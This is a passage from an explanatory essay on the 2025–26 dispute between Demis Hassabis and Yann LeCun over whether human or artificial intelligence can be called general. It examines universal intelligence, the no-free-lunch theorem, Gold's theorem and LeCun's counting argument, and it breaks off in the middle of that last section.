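# The Hassabis–LeCun dispute over general intelligence and what it implies for AGI definitions and forecasts

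## What Hassabis and LeCun said, and when

The Hassabis–LeCun dispute is a public disagreement between two leading AI researchers over whether any intelligence, human or artificial, can be called "general". It began in December 2025. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as chief AI scientist at Meta, dismissed the idea of general intelligence on a podcast, and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, contradicted him on X. Much of the dispute is about vocabulary, as LeCun said, but the vocabulary matters because AI companies, their investors and forecasters use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to name the milestone they expect, and they disagree on what would count as reaching it.

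### Where the terms come from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He was concerned with future weapons, and used the phrase for AI systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and could reason with general knowledge. Few people adopted the phrase. Around 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, suggested the same words to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who needed a title for a book of essays on machines with broad abilities, rather than programs that play one game or recognise one kind of image. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, credits Legg and Goertzel with making the term popular.

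AGI now most often means an AI that matches humans across cognitive tasks, but many people define it differently. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines it as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", so whether a system qualifies depends on the labour market as well as on its cognitive ability.

The dispute also touches on how current AI systems work. A large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each word that could follow. Developers usually then train the model further, for instance by having people rate its answers and adjusting the network towards those that score well.

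In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun defines a world model as a system that takes the state of the world at time *t* and an imagined action, and predicts the state at time *t* + 1. A system that can chain these predictions together can search for a series of actions that leads to a goal state, which LeCun calls planning. For example, someone uses a world model in this sense when they work out whether a sofa will go round the bend in a staircase before lifting it. LeCun holds that a pure LLM has no equivalent of a world model.

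Legg gave a forecast for AGI in mid-December 2025, just as the dispute was starting. He said on DeepMind's podcast that a "minimal AGI", able to handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

### The two men in December 2025

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought the company four years later. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. At the time of the exchange he ran the laboratory that develops Gemini, Google's family of LLMs. He later told his staff that he had been working towards AGI his whole life.

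In 1989 LeCun demonstrated a neural network that read handwritten digits, and in 2018 he shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. He spent twelve years at Meta while also holding a chair at New York University. In November 2025 he announced that he would leave to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a company to develop world models. He later said that Meta's decision to concentrate on LLMs contributed to his departure. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) dates the departure itself to November. That seems slightly early, because The Decoder and Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* both still described him as Meta's "outgoing" researcher after the exchange with Hassabis.

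Both men therefore had a stake in the argument. Hassabis was defending his laboratory's stated goal, and LeCun was about to seek money for a company based on the premise that the rest of the industry had taken the wrong approach. Their arguments deserve close scrutiny for that reason, but there is little reason to think either man was insincere, and LeCun had held his objection long before the company existed.

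### An old complaint about a word

On 18 October 2024 LeCun gave a lecture at Columbia University on how machines might reach human-level intelligence. *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024) quotes him as saying of AGI, "I hate that term." He told the audience that humans are highly specialized but overlook this because they can consider only the problems they are able to imagine. He proposed replacing the term with "advanced machine intelligence" (AMI), which Meta had already adopted. He repeated the point in Paris in February 2025. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes the passage, in which he calls AGI "kind of a misnomer" and explains that his team pronounces AMI as *ami*, the French for "friend".

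LeCun nevertheless told the Columbia audience that human-level AI, by which he means AI with all the capabilities of humans, was possible and desirable. He told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would one day be "as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science". In the same conversation he said that human-level AI is what people really mean by AGI, and that their mistake is the hidden assumption that human intelligence is general.

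LeCun denies that there is any such thing as AGI but grants that machines will eventually surpass people wherever people are intelligent. This has puzzled readers for some time. On the forum LessWrong, a contributor to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* found the position odd, since most readers would call such machines AGI. The discussion there also offered a more charitable reading, that LeCun could simply say he dislikes the term and prefers "human-level AI", which would be a reasonable complaint about terminology. He has said roughly that several times, but he has also said, more emphatically, that general intelligence does not exist, and that claim started the dispute.

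### The exchange

The podcast *The Information Bottleneck* released its interview with LeCun on 15 December 2025 (*EP20*, 2025). In it he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that the concept was "complete BS". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is specialized and our sense of being general is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which he said humans are bad at because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves as a computer does. He added that computers mastered calculus decades ago, but robots still cannot do what any cat can.

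LeCun made a second claim in the interview, which is easily confused with the first because he used almost the same insult for both. According to the listing, he called the plan to reach superintelligence by enlarging LLMs, training them on more synthetic data and hiring thousands of people to correct them "complete bullshit". He also called people who expected AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". These are predictions about engineering that events can confirm or refute, whereas his remark about general intelligence concerns a concept. Someone could accept everything LeCun says about human specialization and still think that LLMs will match humans at every task. Someone could also reject his view of the concept but share his doubts about LLMs, which was close to Hassabis's position.

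Hassabis replied a week later, on Monday 22 December. He wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence, which Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter formalised in 2007, is the ability to act well across all computable environments, and nobody thinks humans have it. But Hassabis wrote that brains are still "extremely general", in the sense that their architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

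Hassabis conceded that a finite system must specialize to some degree in the problems it actually encounters. He accepted this as the practical lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem, the result that no learning or search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. He then used the chess example to support his own view. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, may not play perfect chess, but Hassabis thought it amazing that humans had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

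LeCun answered on X the same day, writing that the disagreement was "largely one of vocabulary". He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level" because, he said, humans are specialized. He supported the claim that humans are specialized with a counting argument that a brain could only ever compute a small share of all possible functions.

Within a day, each man had conceded something. Hassabis accepted that real systems specialize, and LeCun accepted that the dispute was "largely" about a label. The rest of the dispute was not about wording. Whether human minds are narrow or broad is partly a question of fact, and the answer depends heavily on which problems are used to measure them.

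Also on 22 December, Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building its own LLMs, shared Hassabis's reply with the comment "Demis is right". The post drew press attention and made the dispute look like a contest between two sides, but it contained no argument. Goldfeder and colleagues later attributed the charge of confusing general with universal intelligence to both Musk and Hassabis, although the reasoning was Hassabis's alone.

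### From Davos to the present

Hassabis and LeCun's exchange on X took place a month before the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, though Kahn's headline about AI luminaries clashing at Davos could suggest that the dispute happened there. At Davos, the two men spoke at separate events. Hassabis appeared on a panel with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and later gave a talk that Google sponsored. LeCun spoke at a venue called the AI House.

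Their remarks there were closer than the December posts suggest. Both said that the LLMs of the time would not reach human-level intelligence by themselves. Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" AGI, which he defined as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, and thought that "one or two more breakthroughs" might be necessary. The gaps he listed included learning from a few examples, learning continuously and remembering over long periods. LeCun was harsher, saying that LLMs had succeeded "because language is easy" and that the industry would never get to human-level intelligence by training on text alone. He said it needed systems that could predict the consequences of their own actions in the physical world.

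Hassabis and LeCun were both cautious compared with Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Amodei said at Davos that AI would do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years. Altman, who was absent, had said that the field was already moving past human-level AGI towards superintelligence. Hassabis and LeCun disagreed about how much current AI lacked. Hassabis expected a few additions to be enough and put AGI five to ten years away, whereas LeCun wanted a different kind of system.

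In February LeCun set out his side at length in a paper with Goldfeder and two other co-authors. The paper cites both Hassabis's post and Musk's, responds to Hassabis by name, and proposes replacing AGI with a target called Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, measured by how fast a system learns new tasks. LeCun had already backed at least two other names, first "advanced machine intelligence" and then "artificial super intelligence", which he told Manyika he liked because it assumes nothing about the nature of human intelligence.

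On 16 March 2026, Google DeepMind published a framework for measuring progress towards AGI. It compares AI systems with people on ten cognitive faculties, so it still uses human abilities as the standard, which LeCun and his co-authors had just rejected. AMI Labs also announced a large funding round that month, which gave LeCun the money to try his alternative to LLMs.

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis handed the daily running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer. Hassabis is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) places the move among a series of departures and reshuffles at Google as it struggled to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic.

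In January, Hassabis said that the AI systems of the time were "nowhere near" AGI. Seven months later, he wrote in his message to staff that he felt AGI was "close at hand". Google published the message in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The two remarks do not strictly conflict, since the first described existing systems and the second looked ahead, but his tone had clearly changed. LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs and remains a professor at New York University.

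## Three meanings of "general"

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, but "general" has at least three meanings in their dispute. Universal intelligence covers every environment a computer program could simulate. Generality in principle, Hassabis's own sense, concerns what an architecture could learn if it had no practical limits. Human breadth is competence across the cognitive tasks humans can do.

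People have human breadth by definition, and neither Hassabis nor LeCun claims that they have universal intelligence, so the two disagree about whether people are general in principle. Goldfeder and colleagues disagree with Hassabis, arguing that people cannot adapt to every computable task, even with ample time and resources.

### Universal intelligence as Legg and Hutter define it

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for a person, a fly or a chess computer, so they avoided anything that depended on human senses or human tests. They drew on definitions from psychologists and other experts and condensed them into a phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

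Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which for this purpose is just a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. After each action it returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
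- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a "reference machine", which is a universal Turing machine: an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of description halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about one thousandth and a 20-bit environment about one millionth.
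- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Legg and Hutter weighted environments unequally for two reasons. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all get the same share. Legg and Hutter also wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is the best one. In their example, a test question asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Both answers fit the data, and people reject 58 only because the rule behind it is more complicated. Legg and Hutter regard this preference for simpler rules as part of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments,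 but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula they use to measure it.

The restriction to computable environments is less severe than it sounds. An environment can still involve randomness, such as coin tosses, as long as a program could compute the probabilities. Legg and Hutter pointed out that no known law of physics is uncomputable. Without the restriction, the set would include environments that nobody could describe in finite terms or use in a test, and most of them would have little structure for an agent to learn.

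The formula gives a low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue earns a high reward in chess, a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and almost nothing elsewhere. Legg and Hutter compared it with a very crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. This learner scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

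Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every input. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, noted that a computer can only approach the true value in the limit, which makes it hard to build a practical test. Researchers can therefore use the formula to argue that some agents rank above others, as with Deep Blue, but they cannot use it to calculate a person's score.

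A deeper problem with the reference machine is that the length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Switching from one universal machine to another changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. Legg and Hutter expected that number to be small for reasonable machines.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this reassurance does not extend to intelligence scores. Hutter had helped to create the measure they were criticising. They took an arbitrary computable rule for acting and constructed a reference machine that favours it. That machine gives nearly all the weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. The rule then scores almost as high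 as any agent can, even if the rule is to do nothing. They also showed that AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had designed to get the maximum score, can score close to the minimum if it is built around a badly chosen machine and scored on another.

Leike and Hutter called such machines unnatural, and the result gives no reason to think a sensible choice would rank Deep Blue above a person. But they had no agreed test of what is natural. One could require that a machine be easy to translate into a trusted reference machine, but someone would still have to choose the reference. They concluded that the Legg–Hutter score is "entirely subjective". That seems too strong for everyday comparisons, but even the broadest sense of "general" requires someone to decide which problems count most.

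### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hassabis and LeCun also disagree about the no-free-lunch theorem because they weight problems differently. David Wolpert proved a version for learning from examples in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search and optimisation in 1997. In the learning version, if all possible functions are equally likely, every learner does equally well on average at points it has not seen.

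To see why, take three points, A, B and C, and the eight possible functions that give each point the answer yes or no. A learner sees the answers at A and B and has to guess the answer at C. If A is yes and B is no, the function could be yes-no-yes or yes-no-no, and any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true of the other three pairs of answers, so every learner is right for four of the eight functions, or 50%, however sophisticated its method.

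The tie disappears if some functions are more likely than others. Suppose yes-yes-yes and no-no-no each come up a quarter of the time, and the other six functions each come up a twelfth of the time. When A and B agree, one learner predicts that C will match them, and another predicts that C will differ. Both predict yes when A and B differ. The first learner is right two thirds of the time and the second one third.

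Both men accept the theorem. Hassabis conceded specialization to the "target distribution", the mix of problems that a system is actually learning. LeCun told Manyika that, according to such theorems, any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. He and Manyika also discuss a more philosophical version, that no system can solve every problem in the world, so any system must be specialized.

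Something close to LeCun's version follows from the theorem, although the theorem does not mention efficiency. Suppose a learner has to guess yes-or-no answers at 100 unseen points and all functions are equally likely. It will get 75 or more right for fewer than one function in three million. LeCun infers that every learner is specialized. Hassabis can agree and reply that the functions a learner favours are the ones that matter, because the theorem weights all problems equally and problems in the actual world are not equally likely.

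Almost all functions have no pattern. Legg and Hutter explain that there are far too few short programs to describe most long strings of digits. Of all the yes/no lists of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the list. A learner can do little with the rest except memorize them, and no other learner could do better. LeCun made a similar observation to Manyika, saying that any measure of complexity will count almost everything as random. He used it to argue that intelligence must be specialized, but it supports Hassabis at least as well, since a mind loses little by being unable to learn things that have no pattern. The same doubt applies to LeCun's count of the functions that a brain could never compute. His case is stronger for tasks that have a pattern but that people still do badly, such as chess, though that argument doesn't need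 the no-free-lunch theorem.

In 2007, Legg and Hutter answered Bruce Edmonds, who had argued that the theorem made universal intelligence impossible. They replied that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution, which their measure does not use. This is correct, although LeCun could respond that favouring simple environments is a kind of specialization.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task falls towards zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. They present this as another way to frame the no-free-lunch theorem, but the arguments differ, because the theorem would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy. The energy argument also assumes that energy used to learn one task doesn't help with others, when it often does. A child who learns to read, for example,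 can later study law or cookery from books. The energy argument is still a good one against trying to do every computable task well.

A system built for all environments can perform poorly in a particular one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which begins with no knowledge of Earth. Google's driving system has a great deal of such knowledge but would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. The same work cites Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no agent can beat it in one environment without doing worse in another. A year later, Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal across the computable environments, so this property does not set AIXI apart. For any policy, they could construct an environment that rewards it and punishes a given rival. Their result resembles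 the no-free-lunch theorem in giving no reason to prefer one agent until someone decides which environments matter.

### Hassabis's argument from Turing machines

Hassabis did not rest his case on the mix of problems in the world. As quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that the point about generality holds "in theory, in the Turing Machine sense". His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A Turing machine can compute anything computable.
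2. The human brain and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines. (Foundation models are large neural networks, such as LLMs, that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses.)
3. So, given enough time, memory and data, brains and foundation models can learn anything computable.

The first premise is true almost by definition. Alan Turing described his machine in 1936 as a device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, following a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can read a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitate it. Mathematicians normally use "computable" to mean computable by a Turing machine.

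The second premise depends on the word "approximate", because a brain, unlike a Turing machine, has no unlimited tape. A person can make up for this by writing things down. In his reply on X, LeCun accepted that a properly trained human with an unlimited supply of pens and paper is Turing complete, meaning able to carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. But the paper he co-wrote two months later accepted only for the sake of argument that brains are approximately Turing complete, and called this "far from an obvious fact". An LLM also needs outside memory for arbitrarily long computations, because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

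Even if the second premise is true, we can infer little about intelligence from it, because Hassabis's premises are about computing and his conclusion is about learning. A cheap laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, since it can run any program that fits in its memory, but nobody thinks a laptop with no software is generally intelligent. If brains are remarkable, it must be because of what they can learn.

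Being able to carry out a method is different from being able to discover it. Someone who has been taught long division can apply it to numbers they have never seen, but someone shown only the questions and answers might never discover the method. Similarly, a neural network may be large enough to represent a function that its training method fails to find.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967, the mathematician E. Mark Gold published a result that bears directly on the step from computing to learning. He imagined a learner that sees the values of an unknown function one at a time. After each value, the learner guesses a program for computing the function. It "identifies the function in the limit" if, after a finite number of changes, it settles permanently on a correct program. This standard is very lenient because the learner has no deadline, can make any number of mistakes first, and need not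 know when it has succeeded.

Gold proved that no single computable learner can identify every total computable function. A function is total computable if some program gives its value for every input.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with a learner that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. We can build a sequence by running the learner and, after each prediction, writing down the other digit. The learner gets every digit of this sequence wrong, yet the sequence is computable, because the learner is itself a program and swapping a digit is trivial.

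Gold's learner outputs whole programs, so the trick takes more work. Any finite run of digits can be continued with 0s for ever or with 1s for ever. Both sequences are computable, and no program is correct for both, so a learner that can identify every computable sequence must change its current guess at some point along at least one of them. We can search for a continuation on which it does so, keep the digits up to that point, and start again from there. Repeating this for ever produces a computable sequence on which the learner never stops changing its guess, so it never identifies that sequence.

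The theorem applies to brains if, as Hassabis's second premise holds, they work like Turing machines. A brain would then be a computable learner, and there would be some computable function it could not learn. Only an uncomputable learner could avoid this limit. Leike and Hutter cite one example, Ray Solomonoff's method, which weights every possible program by its simplicity. It makes a finite number of errors on any computable binary sequence, but no brain or computer could run it.

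Hassabis's claim that such an architecture can learn "anything computable" is therefore false if taken literally. But the failure is narrow, because the function that the learner cannot learn in Gold's proof is built from the workings of that learner, and there is no reason to expect it to turn up in physics or medicine. Hassabis also made the claim in a post on X, and it would be unfair to read it as a theorem.

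A weaker claim still holds: a person with enough time and paper can carry out any computable procedure they are given, such as running a chess program by hand. This claim does not involve learning from examples.

A claim about learning also still holds if the functions are restricted to those that programs can compute within a stated time limit. The learner can list all such programs, adopt the first one that fits the data, and move to the next whenever its current choice gets something wrong. Because the data eventually contradict every incorrect program but never a correct one, the learner ends up with a correct program. With a generous time limit, the list would cover practically anything people might want to compute.

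However, this method requires an enormous amount of computation. There are about 10³⁰ programs that are 100 bits long, which is roughly the length of a dozen typed characters. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. We also learn little about brains from this method, because brains do not learn by working through lists of programs. To show that brains could learn everything on the list, Hassabis would need an argument about how they learn, which the Turing machine does not provide.

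### Whether efficiency counts

LeCun's main objection was that the brain is highly inefficient for most computational problems under real-world constraints, according to the account carried by the brokerage Webull. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise say that the Turing argument misses the point because people have limited time, memory and attention.

Neural networks are a well-understood example of the gap between what a system can do in theory and what it can do at a reasonable size. According to notes from Washington State University, a network with one hidden layer (a layer of units between its input and its output) can represent any yes/no function of yes/no inputs, but the number of hidden units it needs may grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If the number of units doubled with each extra input, a function of 30 inputs would need about a billion.

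The same is true of continuous functions. UC San Diego's *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* explains that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but no fixed number of units is enough for every function. Networks with two hidden layers do not have this restriction. The arrangement of a system can therefore matter as much as its theoretical reach, which supports LeCun's general point but does not establish that the human brain is badly arranged for the problems people care about.

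Legg and Hutter took the opposite view of efficiency. They wrote that they did not care whether an agent succeeded through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table of stored answers. They also criticised a rival definition, by W. D. Smith, for admitting only problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows fairly slowly with the size of the problem. They thought a definition of intelligence should not include such a practical restriction. But when they considered how to build a usable test, they suggested measures of complexity that take running time into account.

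Hassabis and LeCun disagree about what the word "general" should cover. LeCun thinks that a system which would need longer than the age of the universe to solve a problem cannot solve it in any sense that matters. Hassabis was describing what an architecture could do without such limits. They could disagree about this even if both were right about brains. LeCun's usage is closer to the ordinary one, since people do not usually credit someone with an ability that would take trillions of years to exercise.

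### Human breadth

Human breadth is closer to what most people mean when they call a person's intelligence general, and it doesn't involve an infinite range of problems or unlimited resources. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports an argument that people can recognise clear cases of general intelligence without knowing its exact boundaries. On this view, humans are a clear case, but a pocket calculator is not, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic.

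This use of "general" is common in everyday language. A general store sells a wide range of goods, and its name is accurate even though it doesn't sell everything. LeCun's objection works against the claim that humans can do everything, but not against the weaker claim that they can do many different things.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that this reasoning is circular, because people first define generality in human terms and then use humans as the example of it. The circularity would be a serious fault if human breadth were meant as a discovery about human minds, but it is less serious if human breadth is a convention for setting a target, much as engineers once measured engines against horses. However, such a convention cannot show that human intelligence is broad compared with other possible minds, and Hassabis's phrase "extremely general" suggests that comparison.

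The paper also cites Legg and Hutter in support, saying that they preferred the term "universal intelligence" because human intelligence is "far too limited". But in their introduction, Legg and Hutter use those words to describe judging machines by their resemblance to humans. Their objection supports LeCun's case against human-centred definitions, but not his claim that human minds are narrow.

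Hassabis's best evidence for human breadth is what people have achieved, such as science and the Boeing 747. This evidence is stronger than the Turing argument because people achieved these things with limited time and memory, so LeCun's objection about efficiency does not apply.

They were also collective achievements. No single person could design a 747, and most people could not contribute to the design without years of training. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish the wide range of tasks an average educated adult can do from humanity's ability to specialize in fields such as medicine, plumbing or advanced mathematics. An AI that matched one educated adult would be far less capable than one that matched the best specialist in every field, yet "human breadth" could describe either.

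## LeCun's argument that human intelligence is specialized

LeCun gives three main reasons for thinking that human intelligence is specialized. Cheap machines beat the best humans at chess, tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines and vice versa, and there are problems that people cannot perceive. In his reply to Hassabis on X, he added a less persuasive argument, a calculation meant to show how small a share of all possible functions a brain could compute.

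### Chess

On The Information Bottleneck, LeCun said humans are bad at chess because searching for a good move takes so much memory. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, and each of those allows about 30 replies, so there are about 810,000 possible sequences for the next four moves, two by each side. For the next six moves, there are more than 700 million. A computer can work through a large share of these sequences and keep track of the results. LeCun told Manyika that if people had general intelligence, nobody could buy a $30 gadget that beats them at chess.

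Goldfeder and colleagues strengthen the chess example by using Magnus Carlsen. An ordinary person may play badly only for lack of practice, but Carlsen is about as well adapted to the game as a human can be. They argue that even he is good only by comparison with other humans, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better on a modern computer.

This is convincing evidence that people play chess far below the best possible level. But a limit on how well people do one task is little evidence of how many tasks they can do. An athlete who came tenth in every Olympic event would win no medals but would still be a remarkable all-rounder. The $30 gadget plays better chess than its owner but can do nothing else, so it would be odd to call its intelligence more general.

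LeCun also points out that people once made careers out of filling in tables of logarithms, and that science fiction writers used to have characters test a robot's intelligence by asking it to solve an integral symbolically. Computers now do both easily. These examples make it harder to dismiss chess as an isolated weakness, but they have the same limitation, because people could do these tasks, only more slowly and with more mistakes.

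Goldfeder and colleagues' example of echolocation is better, since most people cannot do it at all. Some blind people do learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for the echoes, though much less precisely than bats.

Hassabis instead took chess as evidence that human intelligence is general, because brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented it. The game is roughly 1,500 years old, so evolution cannot have selected people for skill at it, let alone for designing airliners.

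This is a problem for Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that people adapt superbly "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address" but not outside it. Either that range includes chess and aircraft design, and so is very wide, or people have adapted rather well to tasks outside it.

LeCun could answer that people invent things that suit their own minds. Chess has lasted because people can learn and enjoy it, and engineers build airliners out of parts they understand. A different kind of mind might have invented a game that no human could follow. This is a fair caution about inventions, but it is weaker against science, which Hassabis also mentioned, because physicists worked out quantum mechanics even though they could not choose how atoms behave.

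Chess is also mixed evidence for LeCun's complaint that brains are inefficient. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov in 1997, yet it won the match by a single point. A grandmaster can consciously examine only a few, so Kasparov must have got far more out of each one. The human method was never crude, though it looks less impressive now that better programs let a phone beat the world champion.

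### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa. For example, people can walk across a cluttered room without thinking, which is difficult for a robot, but computers can easily do calculus, which people find hard.

Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this to evolution. The skills that come most naturally to people are the ones that mattered most for their ancestors' survival, and they aren't necessarily simple. Chess and calculus feel hard because nobody's survival depended on them. They call this a clear illustration of "the illusion of our generality".

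The paradox undermines the common argument that because people can do something as hard as mathematics, they could do anything. Mathematics may be hard only for people. But the paradox is weaker evidence that human abilities are narrow. Brains and computers each do well where the other does badly, which would be just as true if both had broad abilities.

Language also complicates the evolutionary explanation. Children learn to talk without formal lessons, so one would expect talking to be hard for machines. It was hard for decades, until LLMs became fluent by learning to predict text. LeCun told Manyika he was surprised by how well such a simple form of prediction worked.

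LeCun's explanation is that a language has a finite number of words, so a model can give each possible next word a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. This seems right, but it means that a task's difficulty depends on the structure of the data, so how easy the task feels to a person is a poor guide to whether it is easy or hard for a machine.

Goldfeder and colleagues also draw on ecology. An organism that can live in many environments has traits suited to each, but never the ideal combination for any one, so natural selection tends to favour animals that closely fit their local conditions. People are an awkward case for this argument because they live in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic, largely by learning different techniques in each place. The paper calls this talent "specialized adaptation", though most people would call an animal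 that specializes in learning new things a generalist.

### Blind spots

LeCun's third reason is that human intelligence feels general only because people cannot perceive what they are missing. He gave Manyika the example of a gas. Its full state includes the position and velocity of every molecule, which nobody could measure. Physicists instead use the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of the gas and ignores nearly everything else. LeCun said people use the words "entropy" or "heat" for what they do not know about the gas. He has suggested elsewhere that the molecules might be moving in a highly structured way that human brains are not wired to notice.

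LeCun has also imagined a surgeon cutting an infant's optic nerve and reconnecting its fibres in a fixed random order. All the information would still reach the brain. But neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, which works because neighbouring points in a scene usually belong to the same object. After the operation, signals from neighbouring points would arrive far apart. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other children.

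Nobody has tried this, but the prediction is plausible, and it is probably his best argument. The scrambled signals would still contain plenty of pattern, and a computer program could work out the original order by noting which fibres tend to be active together. The problem is therefore learnable, but a human brain would handle it badly because its wiring suits a different one.

Hassabis could accept all of this, since he had already conceded that real systems specialize. Assuming that neighbouring points belong together is useful for any creature that lives in a world of solid objects.

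The wider claim about blind spots is hard to test. LeCun can cite chess as an example only because people know they are bad at it. If there are problems nobody can conceive of, nobody can list them, estimate how many there are or say whether they matter.

People have also found ways around some of the limits of their senses. They cannot see infrared light, but they discovered it and built cameras that detect it. They cannot see molecules either, but they worked out that heat, one of LeCun's examples, is the motion of molecules.

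### The counting argument

LeCun tries to calculate how much people are missing without naming any of it. He treats a task as a yes/no function, a rule that assigns yes or no to every possible input. Recognising a face is one such task, because the brain receives a pattern of signals from the eye and decides whether the face is there.

A device with three inputs, each either on or off, illustrates the method. The inputs can form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. A function assigns an output, either on or off, to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions.

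Suppose the device has four switches. Three of them choose which inputs to count, and the device outputs 1 if an odd number of the chosen inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The fourth switch reverses the output. Four switches have 2⁴ = 16 settings, so the device can compute at most 16 of the 256 functions, or one in sixteen. It cannot, for example, compute whether at least two of its inputs are on. A different design could compute that function, but no design with four switches could compute more than 16 functions.

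In general, n inputs allow 2^(2ⁿ) functions, and a device with b bits of settings can compute at most 2^b of them. LeCun applies this to the eye and the brain:

1. An optic nerve has about one million fibres. If each is either active or inactive, they can form 2^1,000,000 patterns, which is about 10^301,030.
2. The number of possible yes/no functions is therefore about 2^(10^301,030).
3. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. If it takes 32 bits to describe each one, the whole brain has 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits of settings.
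4. So a brain can compute at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) of those functions.

The arithmetic is correct, and the conclusion does not depend on the exact assumptions. Real nerve fibres are more complicated than switches, and 32 bits per synapse is a guess, but even a brain a trillion times larger would not visibly change the result. 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits are enough to store a complete table of answers for 51 binary inputs, but not for 52. Even an eight-by-eight black-and-white picture, which has 64 inputs, allows far more functions than any brain could cover.

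But the same is true of every finite system. An LLM with a trillion 16-bit parameters, the numbers it learns in training, has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of settings. A thermostat with 32 temperature settings has five bits. The table shows the result if each received the same million inputs as the brain.

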